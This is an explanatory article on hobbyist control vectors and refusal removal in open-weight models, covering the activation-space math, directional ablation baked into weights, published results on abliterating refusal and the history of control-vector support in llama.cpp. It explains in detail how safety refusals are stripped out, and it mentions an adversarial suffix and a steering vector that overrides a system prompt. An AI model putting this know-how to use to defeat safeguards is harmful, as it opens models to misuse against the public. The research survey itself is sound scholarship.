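# Hobbyist use of control vectors and refusal removal on open-weight language models

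## Open-weight models, refusals and directions in activation space

A control vector is a list of numbers that a user adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to steer its behaviour towards cheerfulness or formal prose, for instance. Refusal removal is a related edit that stops a model from declining requests. Both come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Hobbyists now apply both to models on their own computers, which is possible only because some developers publish their models' weights.

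### What the release of weights allows

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model consists of billions of them and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models open source, but most developers withhold the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

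So the downloader gets the result of that spending almost for free. The best open-weight models are also less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, according to the same survey. Chinese developers, notably DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), did much of the catching up. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019.

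Open weights let users keep sensitive data off other people's servers, small teams adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and outside researchers study a model's internals, as the steering researchers of 2023 did. But they also let users alter a model's safeguards, and nobody can revoke that ability after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made the closed GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI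 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer they rated well. If raters score a polite refusal to help with a crime above an answer that helps, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers then write prompts designed to get around the refusals and train the model to refuse those as well, a step called adversarial training.

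Refusal training produces a tendency spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no list of banned topics for a user to delete. The model also keeps the knowledge it needs to answer the questions it refuses. Bengio and colleagues present refusal training as a way to make models resist misuse even when they possess potentially dangerous knowledge. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is a more durable safeguard. Refusals are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments in which fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, cheaply undid safety behaviour.

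A company that hosts its own model has other safeguards besides refusals. It can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, close the accounts of abusers and ask customers who they are. No company sees the requests made to a downloaded copy, and although a developer may ship a filter with the weights, Casper and colleagues observe that anyone running the model on their own machine can trivially switch it off. On a local copy, the trained refusal is therefore the only obstacle to a request that the model has the knowledge to answer, so a technique that removes refusals matters much more for open weights than for a hosted chatbot.

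### Running a model at home

The main place to get a model is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts model files much as GitHub hosts code. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Most of the models come from users who download an existing model, change it and upload the new version under their own names. Constellation Research (2026), quoting a Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 such derivatives for the Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. The site publishes download figures and records which model derives from which. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, takes its primary data from the site.

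To use a model, a hobbyist also needs an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text. Clyburn (2026), in *The state of open source AI models in 2025*, says users usually download a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face and run it with an engine such as Ollama. Ollama also has its own registry, from which users can download ready-made local models by name.

llama.cpp, which the developer Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023, made this hobby possible. In its first description, quoted by Willison (2026) in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, the goal was to run a model on a MacBook, and the code "was hacked in an evening". Willison ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop the month llama.cpp came out, and a 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. When Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026,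 the company's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) called llama.cpp "the fundamental building block for local inference".

Quantisation can make a model small enough to run on a laptop by storing each weight at lower precision. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so 7 billion of them take up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits each they take up 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead, and the model loses a little quality. llama.cpp stores models in the GGUF file format, usually in quantised form, and Hugging Face lets visitors filter its catalogue by that format and by the programs that can open it. By July 2026 the Japanese IT firm Classmethod (2026) regarded 4-bit files as the normal choice for local use and measured a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at 108 tokens a second, far faster than people read. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases,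 the largest of which has 952 billion parameters and would still take up some 476 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice, hobbyists can therefore alter mostly small and medium-sized open-weight models.

### A concept as a direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors as they stand, computes something, and adds the result back in. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$,

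$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + f_l\big(\mathbf{x}_1^{(l)},\dots,\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $f_l$ stands for everything the layer does, including attention, the mechanism that carries information forward from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The running vector is the residual stream, and its values at any point are activations. Whatever a later layer knows about the text so far, it has to get from there.

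A vector of $d$ numbers can be treated as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. In GPT-2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, $d$ is 1,600. A direction in that space is a vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length one, and the dot product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along it. When researchers describe cheerfulness as a direction, they mean that for some $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ this dot product is high when the text is cheerful and low when it is gloomy. The trait can be represented by a mixture of all 1,600 entries rather than by any single one.

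Control vectors depend on a stronger claim, that pushing $\mathbf{x}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ makes the model write more cheerfully. The weaker claim does not guarantee this, since a direction might track a trait without influencing it, as a thermometer tracks the weather. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) count a successful reading as evidence of correlation only, and ask for an intervention with a measured change in behaviour before anyone claims causation.

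### Estimating a direction from two sets of prompts

Finding such a direction is easier than it sounds. Take a set $P$ of cheerful prompts and a set $N$ of gloomy ones, alike in every other respect. Run each through the model and record the activation at layer $l$ on the last token. (The last token is the usual choice because attention has by then given it access to the whole of the preceding text, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains.) Then average each set and subtract:

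$$\mathbf{v}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{x}^{(l)}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbf{x}^{(l)}(n), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)} = \frac{\mathbf{v}^{(l)}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}^{(l)}\rVert}.$$

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose two cheerful prompts have activations (3, 1) and (3, 5), and two gloomy ones have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (3, 3) and (1, 3), and their difference is (2, 0). The second coordinate, which varied for reasons unrelated to mood, cancels out, leaving only the first, on which the two sets consistently differ.

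The method picks up anything on which the sets consistently differ, which is also its weakness. If all the cheerful prompts happened to mention holidays, the direction would be partly about holidays. The programmer vgel describes a similar problem in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a blog post from early 2024 about building, among other things, a vector for being on psychedelic drugs. The obvious opposite was "sober", but that word brought alcohol into the vector, so vgel used "sober from psychedelic drugs" instead. Most of the skill in the procedure seems to lie in choosing contrasts like this one.

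Instead of subtracting averages, some researchers apply principal component analysis to the differences between paired prompts. This standard statistical method finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough for this approach. None of these variants requires training, because the model only runs forwards, as it does in ordinary use, and the rest is arithmetic on the recorded numbers.

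vgel followed the same recipe with an instruction to act extremely happy and another to act extremely sad, and then asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, what being an AI feels like. Unaltered, the model replied that it had no feelings. With the vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic"; with the vector subtracted, it wrote of feeling worthless. Writing the code for the prompts took about ten lines, and fitting the vector took about a minute.

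### Steering research before 2024

Earlier methods of steering models through their activations took more work. A 2020 method used a separately trained classifier to nudge the activations, and a 2022 method found each new vector by gradient descent, an iterative search. In May 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed on GPT-2-XL that the search was unnecessary, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it processed other text. This technique is called activation addition. In one test they steered the model towards weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the vector.

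A direction computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, though, and GPT-2-XL was already an old model with little or no refusal training. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues applied the idea to modern chat models, named the field representation engineering and published their code. They studied concepts including honesty, power-seeking, emotion and harmlessness, and divided the work into reading a concept from the activations and then controlling it. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps that division.

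In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so almost nothing else varied. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to be safe. In the 13-billion-parameter version, subtracting the refusal vector cut the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.56. This was a modest effect, measured on multiple-choice questions, and the model was still far from answering every request. Larger multipliers had a stronger effect but degraded the text. It is still unclear how much steering a model can take before its abilities suffer, a question that *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines for this method.

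Panickssery and colleagues also reported that making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Making the vector used less than a quarter of the processor time, but fine-tuning was already quick, which weakens the claim that steering research made models easy to alter.

### From papers to tools

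The human effort was also small by the standards of AI research. Gavin Leech, a co-author, lists 190 hours of work on the activation-addition paper, which first circulated as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), *Activation Addition*. vgel's post appeared within months of the representation-engineering paper and came with a free software package that let people make a control vector in under a minute.

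In a questionnaire about how their work might affect catastrophic risks from AI, Zou and colleagues wrote that it could make people worry less about deceptive AI systems and so race harder to build them. They did not discuss users turning the same controls against a model's safety training, although one of their own experiments hinted at this. As vgel summarises it, steering a model strongly enough towards happiness could make it forget that pipe bombs are bad. The omission may be because the questionnaire is mainly about AI systems that escape human control.

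Dates, code and computing bills can largely establish how much time, money and skill it took to turn these papers into tools in general use. What the tools unlocked is harder to establish. A test can show in an afternoon that a model now answers a request it used to decline. Researchers use the term "uplift" for a person's ability to do more harm with the model than they could have done with a search engine and some patience. Whether there is any uplift depends on what the model knew in the first place and on what the person does with the answer.

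## What the mathematics of adding and removing a direction shows

A user can add a direction to a model's activations or remove it from them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did both with refusal, and abliteration grew out of the removal. The two operations aren't exact opposites, because adding a direction changes every token's activations by the same amount, while removing it changes each token's activations only by as much of the direction as they contain.

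### Adding and removing on three numbers

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation of one token and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ a direction of length one. A control vector adds a fixed amount,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + a\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

where the user chooses the strength $a$, and a negative $a$ pushes the other way. Directional ablation measures how much of the direction the activation contains and subtracts exactly that:

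$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

After ablation this dot product, the activation's component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, is zero, since $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x})(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}})$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}} = 1$.

In a model whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, the direction might be $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If one token has the activation (5, 0, 2), its component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. If another has the activation (4, −3, 2), its component is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

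| Activation | Component | After adding 2 | After subtracting 3 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (6.2, 1.6, 2) | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | (3.2, −2.4, 2) |
| (4, −3, 2) | 0 | (5.2, −1.4, 2) | (2.2, −5.4, 2) | (4, −3, 2) |

For the token (5, 0, 2), subtracting 3 along the direction gives the same result as ablation, because the token's component is 3. The other token has a component of 0, so the same subtraction takes it to −3, a value that may never have occurred in training, while ablation leaves it unchanged. If the direction represents refusal, ablation doesn't change a prompt that has no component along it, so nobody has to write a rule for deciding which prompts to alter.

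Zero isn't always the right target, though. Suppose harmless prompts have an average component $c$ of 1. Ablation then takes away something that harmless prompts normally have, and a harmful prompt set to zero doesn't resemble them either. A corrected version moves the component to the harmless average instead:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x} - c)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

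Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed an edit of this kind in 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which reviews methods of refusal removal, reports that plain ablation made a model with the unusual RWKV design write nonsense, while the corrected version kept it coherent.

### Moving the edit into the weights

The changes described so far happen while the model runs and require software that can intervene between layers. A user can also ablate a direction by editing the weights, and the change then applies in any program that loads the model.

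Each layer writes to the residual stream through its attention part and its feed-forward part. Each of these ends by multiplying some internal vector $\mathbf{z}$ by a weight matrix $W$, so its output is $W\mathbf{z}$. Ablating that output gives

$$W\mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W\mathbf{z}) = \big(W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W)\big)\,\mathbf{z} = W'\mathbf{z}.$$

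The edited matrix $W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W)$ therefore produces the ablated output for every possible $\mathbf{z}$. To see it in numbers, let the columns of $W$ be the two activations from the table. Then $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W = (3, 0)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 0 & -3\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.8\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.2 & 4\\ -2.4 & -3\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

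whose columns are the ablated activations.

The change is one column multiplied by one row, so every column of it is a multiple of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, the lowest rank that any change can have. In GPT-2-XL, a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix has 2.56 million entries, yet 3,200 numbers are enough to describe its edit. That doesn't mean that few weights change. Most entries may move, each by a small amount and in a rigid pattern. (Adding a direction has an equivalent in the weights as well, but it is a constant added to a layer's output and leaves the matrices alone.)

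The proof assumes that a single matrix produced the activation, but the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and everything the layers have added since. Editing one matrix removes $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from only one term of that sum, and the other terms still contribute along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Ablating a sum is the same as ablating each of its terms, so the equivalence holds if someone edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix. Arditi and colleagues prove it under that condition.

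In a standard 64-layer model, this means 128 matrices and the embedding. A mixture-of-experts model has far more, because each layer contains many alternative sub-networks with their own matrices. *Autoresearch*, a 2026 blog post, counts 257 writing matrices per layer in DeepSeek V4 Flash, or about 11,000 in the whole model. That model also mixes several parallel streams at the end of each layer, so no single matrix produces the resulting activation.

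Some newer designs break the equivalence in another way. Gemma 2 and 4 and OLMo 2 and 3.1 rescale a component's output before it enters the stream, multiplying each number by its own factor, or gain. For example, gains of 1, 2 and 1 turn the cleaned output (3.2, −2.4, 2) into (3.2, −4.8, 2), which has a component of −1.92 along the direction the edit was meant to remove. Only equal gains would keep that component at zero. Young points out that direction-based weight edits are therefore incomplete on four of the eight models in the main part of the study, regardless of those models' safety training.

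### Refusal in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal lies along a direction by testing 13 open-weight chat models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and 01.AI, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The algebra alone does not imply this. They posted a preview on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, on 27 April 2024, and presented the full paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year.

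For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. Each difference was a candidate direction. They then used a small separate set of prompts to choose the candidate that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's output little.

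The researchers then removed the chosen direction at every layer and every token while the model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They checked whether each answer contained a stock phrase of refusal such as "I'm sorry", and whether a separate classifier judged the answer safe. The classifier matters because a model can skip the apology and still write nothing harmful. Refusals fell sharply across the models, and Llama 3 8B went from refusing 95% of the instructions to refusing 1%. When the researchers instead added the direction at a single layer, the models began refusing harmless requests.

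Together the two experiments supply the evidence of causation that Zou and colleagues had asked for in 2023.

The weight edit had more varied results on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. With its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests. The edited Llama 2 7B did so for 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Llama 2's default prompt explicitly tells the model to be safe, and the edited model apparently still followed that instruction even though its refusal direction had been removed.

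Ordinary abilities changed little. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, against 79.9 before. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it dropped consistently, with Llama 3 70B falling from 61.8 to 59.5. Many of its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Part of the drop also seems to come from imprecise directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) compares the averaged direction with one found by gradient descent with a penalty for side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the other direction cut it to 51.4.

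Arditi and colleagues also checked other explanations, including that the edit only stops a model from producing certain phrases. An edited model could still write "I cannot help with that" when a user asked for those words, which rules this out. They also found that subtracting the direction instead of ablating it got past refusals but harmed the prediction of ordinary text more, much as the toy example would suggest.

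Another test used a string of nonsense characters, found by automatic search, that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added to the end of a request. Harmful prompts with this suffix had a much smaller component along the refusal direction, while a random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. So an attack that doesn't change the weights can suppress the same direction, at least in this one small model.

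The researchers don't know what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger, and the name "refusal direction" describes only its effect. They regard their method as proof that such directions exist, and expect that others could extract better ones. They thought publication would add little risk because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

### One direction, several, or a cone

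The title of their paper says "a single direction", and later researchers have disputed the word "single". Several directions can replace one in the ablation formula without much trouble. Given $k$ directions of length one, all at right angles to each other,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i^\top\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i,$$

and the matching weight edit has rank $k$, or less if the matrix wrote nothing along some of them. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, looks for a set of this kind cheaply, and would like the algorithm to work out $k$ by itself.

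Wollschläger and colleagues made the most developed case that refusal involves several directions. They used gradient descent to search for directions that make the model more likely to refuse when added, and that make it answer harmful requests but behave normally on harmless ones when removed. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every mixture $\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N$ of $N$ perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and removing them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Performance fell as they added dimensions, and it fell faster in the smaller Qwen models.

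Removing one direction can weaken another at right angles to it. The component along the second direction is unchanged at the point of removal, but later layers process the altered activation and may add less of that component. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a direction perpendicular to the averaged one also weakened the averaged one in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) unchanged at every layer.

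They found several refusal directions that came close to this standard, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, they also removed several independent directions together. The success rate rose with each added direction, passed the rate for removing the single averaged direction once four were removed, and then levelled off. Combining averaged directions from different layers did not help. This is good evidence that refusal in that model depends on more than one direction. It is also evidence that removing one averaged direction does as much as removing two or three of the independent ones.

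Piras and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space and shows up as several closely related directions. They sort harmful prompts into groups by their activations and take a direction from each group. With a single group, this method reduces to the usual difference of averages. They report that removing several of these directions suppresses refusal better than removing one.

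The number of axes needed to describe refusal may depend on which refusals one counts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model declines an innocent request. A single axis captured more of the variation among refusals of harmful requests than among over-refusals, and capturing 80% of the variation took substantially more axes for over-refusals.

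Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 categories of non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as human. Each category had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

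Yet adding any of these directions to Gemma 2 9B at the reported strength made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful and 93% of benign test prompts. The style of refusal varied. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced remarks about not being human, and the one from incomplete questions produced short, confused replies.

By contrast, removing a direction taken from one category usually failed on the others, and on Gemma 2 no such direction unlocked more than 14.1% of the harmful prompts that the model had refused. But removing a single direction averaged over all 11 categories unlocked 81.1% on Gemma 2, 69.5% on Llama 3 8B and 87.1% on Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are each active only occasionally. They found a core of features shared by all the categories, plus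 a long tail of features specific to a style or topic.

Simple geometry may account for much of the contrast between adding and removing. Suppose that refusal depends on the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and that someone uses another direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ whose cosine similarity with it is $c$. Adding $a\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ raises the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ by $ac$, so with $c = 0.5$ the user can simply double the strength. Ablation has no strength to turn up in this way. If the activation is a multiple $s$ of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, apart from parts unrelated to either direction, then removing $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ leaves a component of

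$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}' = s - (sc)\,c = s\,(1 - c^2).$$

At $c = 0.5$, removing the direction leaves three quarters of the refusal signal. A crude direction can therefore be accurate enough to cause refusals but not to remove them.

### Why several directions need not mean several removals

A model may represent several things that contribute to a refusal and still depend on one of them. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found one direction for the harmfulness of a request, at the tokens of the user's instruction, and a separate one for refusing, at the tokens just after it. Under some attacks, the model still represented the request as harmful but answered anyway. If representing a request as harmful normally leads to refusal, blocking the refusal is enough to make the model answer, even if the representation of harm remains.

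If a model instead had several separate routes to refusal and any one of them sufficed, an editor would have to block them all. The results on Gemma 2 2B suggest that this happens on a small scale. Both arrangements contain several directions, so describing the shape of the representation can't distinguish them. The only way to tell them apart is to remove the directions and count the remaining refusals.

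Even that count is easy to misread. Young lists reasons why refusals might survive the removal of one direction even if no second direction is responsible: the uneven gains in newer designs may let part of the signal back in, later layers sometimes compensate for a part that an editor has disabled, and the prompts used to estimate the direction may have contaminated it. Better results from a method that removes more directions don't settle the matter either, because such methods usually differ in other ways too, such as how they choose the strength of the edit.

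Young's review also covers evidence for a single main direction. Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals triggered by safety concerns. In Llama 3 8B, another group found one dominant direction that governed refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, including one for role-play, that adjusted it. Young concludes that a representation with many dimensions does not show that many directions need to be removed, and adds that each extra removal reduces the model's capacity.

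Current evidence suggests that models represent refusal with more than a single direction. Even so, one direction is roughly all that someone needs to edit a model's refusal behavior, provided it comes from a broad enough set of prompts. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may differ for larger models.

### What the edit requires

Removing the refusal direction requires the model's weights, a few hundred prompts and enough computing power to run the model on them. Like making a control vector, it takes no training, and unlike fine-tuning on harmful examples, it doesn't require harmful answers to the prompts. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Later programs choose the layer and strength automatically by trying many versions, which takes more computing time but means the user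 doesn't need to understand the method.

The edit also adds no knowledge to the model. It only removes what the edited matrices wrote along one direction, so if training didn't give the model a dangerous capability, the edit won't either. The mathematics explains why removing refusals takes little compute, but it doesn't predict who will do it, how many people will use the edited models or what they will ask for.

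## The software record of control vectors in llama.cpp

Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which described adding a direction to a model's activations, in October 2023. About five and a half months later, on 15 March 2024, llama.cpp's developers accepted code for doing this with control vectors. The project's history is public, so most of the later steps also have exact dates.

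| Step | Date | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| vgel creates the repeng library's public repository | 21 January 2024 | 3½ months |
| llama.cpp accepts control vectors (pull request 5970) | 15 March 2024 | 5½ months |
| llama.cpp gains its own vector generator (7514) | 15 June 2024 | 8½ months |
| A fix covers model families left out before (8060) | late June 2024 | just under 9 months |
| Support reaches the remaining families (20653) | about March 2026 | about 2½ years |

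A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the program's maintainers accept or reject. The last two dates are estimates from the numbers and dates of neighbouring changes.

### From a library to four lines of code

In January, before llama.cpp supported control vectors, the GitHub user 9a9o (2024) asked its developers in *Request* for a way to adjust a model layer by layer. 9a9o had come across a program that subtracts the effect of a "negative prompt", a description of behaviour the user doesn't want, but admitted to not understanding the details. Others in the discussion pointed to an earlier attempt at steering in llama.cpp, which worked but couldn't use a graphics card. One of them thought the small community around such methods still consisted mostly of alignment researchers. A maintainer explained that users could already alter activations through a recently added hook,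 but only very slowly, and that a fast version would need changes to the core of the program.

vgel, whose full name is Theia Vogel, made those changes. By then vgel had already released repeng, the Python library that accompanied the blog post about Mistral-7B. In its documentation, vgel (2024), in *repeng*, acknowledges taking some of the code from the repository that Zou and colleagues had published under a permissive licence. In February Willison recommended the post to readers of his own blog and called control vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". The merge into llama.cpp came 54 days after vgel created the repository. *Commit Graph*, the project's log of changes, credits Vogel, with Gerganov as co-author. One programmer therefore wrote the popular explanation, the library and the llama.cpp feature, and started from code that the researchers had given away.

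The llama.cpp change, *llama : add support for control vectors*, is about 400 lines long, most of which read and check the vector file. Four lines do the steering by adding each layer's vector, if there is one, to that layer's output. The user chooses the strength and the range of layers. Someone who wants a model to be both cheerful and terse can supply two vector files. The program scales and sums them when it loads, so two vectors require no more computation per token than one.

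Adding a control vector doesn't change the model's weights, so a vector made with the full-precision model also works on the quantised copies that most hobbyists run. Making a vector with repeng still required Python and, in vgel's examples, a 16-bit copy of the model.

The June 2024 generator removed both requirements. It runs inside llama.cpp's own code and accepts quantised GGUF files. *Commit Graph* records some of the problems that the generator's developers, Xuan Son Nguyen and Christian Zhou-Zheng, had with it. An early version wrote files that llama.cpp accepted but that produced gibberish. They wrote that the vector from a later version "clearly has the right idea, but makes the model incoherent".

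Ten days after the generator's release, Nguyen fixed a bug that had produced inverted vectors. The mistake is easy to make because principal component analysis finds a line without determining which end is, say, the happy one. Nguyen also added the simpler method of subtracting averages. Two days later, a hobbyist called jukofyork repaired the code that loads vectors. In 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still included *cvector-generator* in its llama.cpp package.

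### Models that ignored their vectors

At the time, llama.cpp had a separate function for each model family, and jukofyork complained in *Great work!* about the "lots of duplicated code". Vogel added the four steering lines to only one of these functions. The loading code checked that a vector had the right length for the model but not that the model's function would use it. A user with a model from another family could therefore load a vector, see no error message and get exactly the same text as without it.

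In June a contributor to llama.cpp found that the functions for Qwen2 and for Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, lacked the step that applies control vectors. The contributor moved that step into a shared routine, made every model's function call it, and marked the change "needs testing". But each new model family still needed a function that called the routine, and developers left the call out of some. The 2026 change added the call for Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Next, and then for "the rest of the models".

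How quickly the research became a usable tool depended on the model. People with a supported model in early 2024 waited less than six months, but some newer models had no steering in llama.cpp until two years after the first merge. The longer delay was due more to routine maintenance than to mathematical difficulty, since each repair repeated an addition that had been in the program since 2024.

### Mood, honesty and prose style

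vgel made vectors for honesty, laziness, creativity and political leaning, among other things. The honesty vector shows what the adjustable strength is for. Asked what to tell the boss after a late party, Mistral-7B with the vector strongly subtracted suggested saying that the sky was green. With less subtraction it came up with a believable lie, that the party had been a work event. With very little, it admitted to a late "social gathering" and left it at that. A prompt telling the model to be untruthful produced much the same kind of lie as the middle setting, so the vector's advantage was that vgel could turn the dishonesty up or down without rewording anything.

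The other direction also had a limit. When vgel added too much honesty, the model began repeating that a global pandemic had caused a global pandemic.

Another vector represented an assistant's loyalty to a car dealership. vgel instructed Mistral to discuss only cars, then asked it to name the seventh planet, insisting that the question was car-related. The model wrongly answered Saturn without the vector, but described the seventh car in the inventory when the vector was applied. vgel explained that a user can add words to distract a model from its instructions, but a control vector acts on every token, whatever the user writes.

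The same property can work against safety instructions. The happiness vector led Mistral to begin answering a dangerous request even though its system prompt told it to refuse unsafe ones. vgel thought this was particularly easy for anyone with access to the raw model, but added that Mistral had less safety training than GPT-4 and that there were many other ways around that training.

By 19 March 2024, four days after the merge, the user trollkotze had uploaded a set of control vectors for the model Miqu to Hugging Face, and ChuckMcSneed had asked in *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng* for the modified software needed to run them. trollkotze supplied it, along with a file of emotion prompts that users could edit to make their own vectors.

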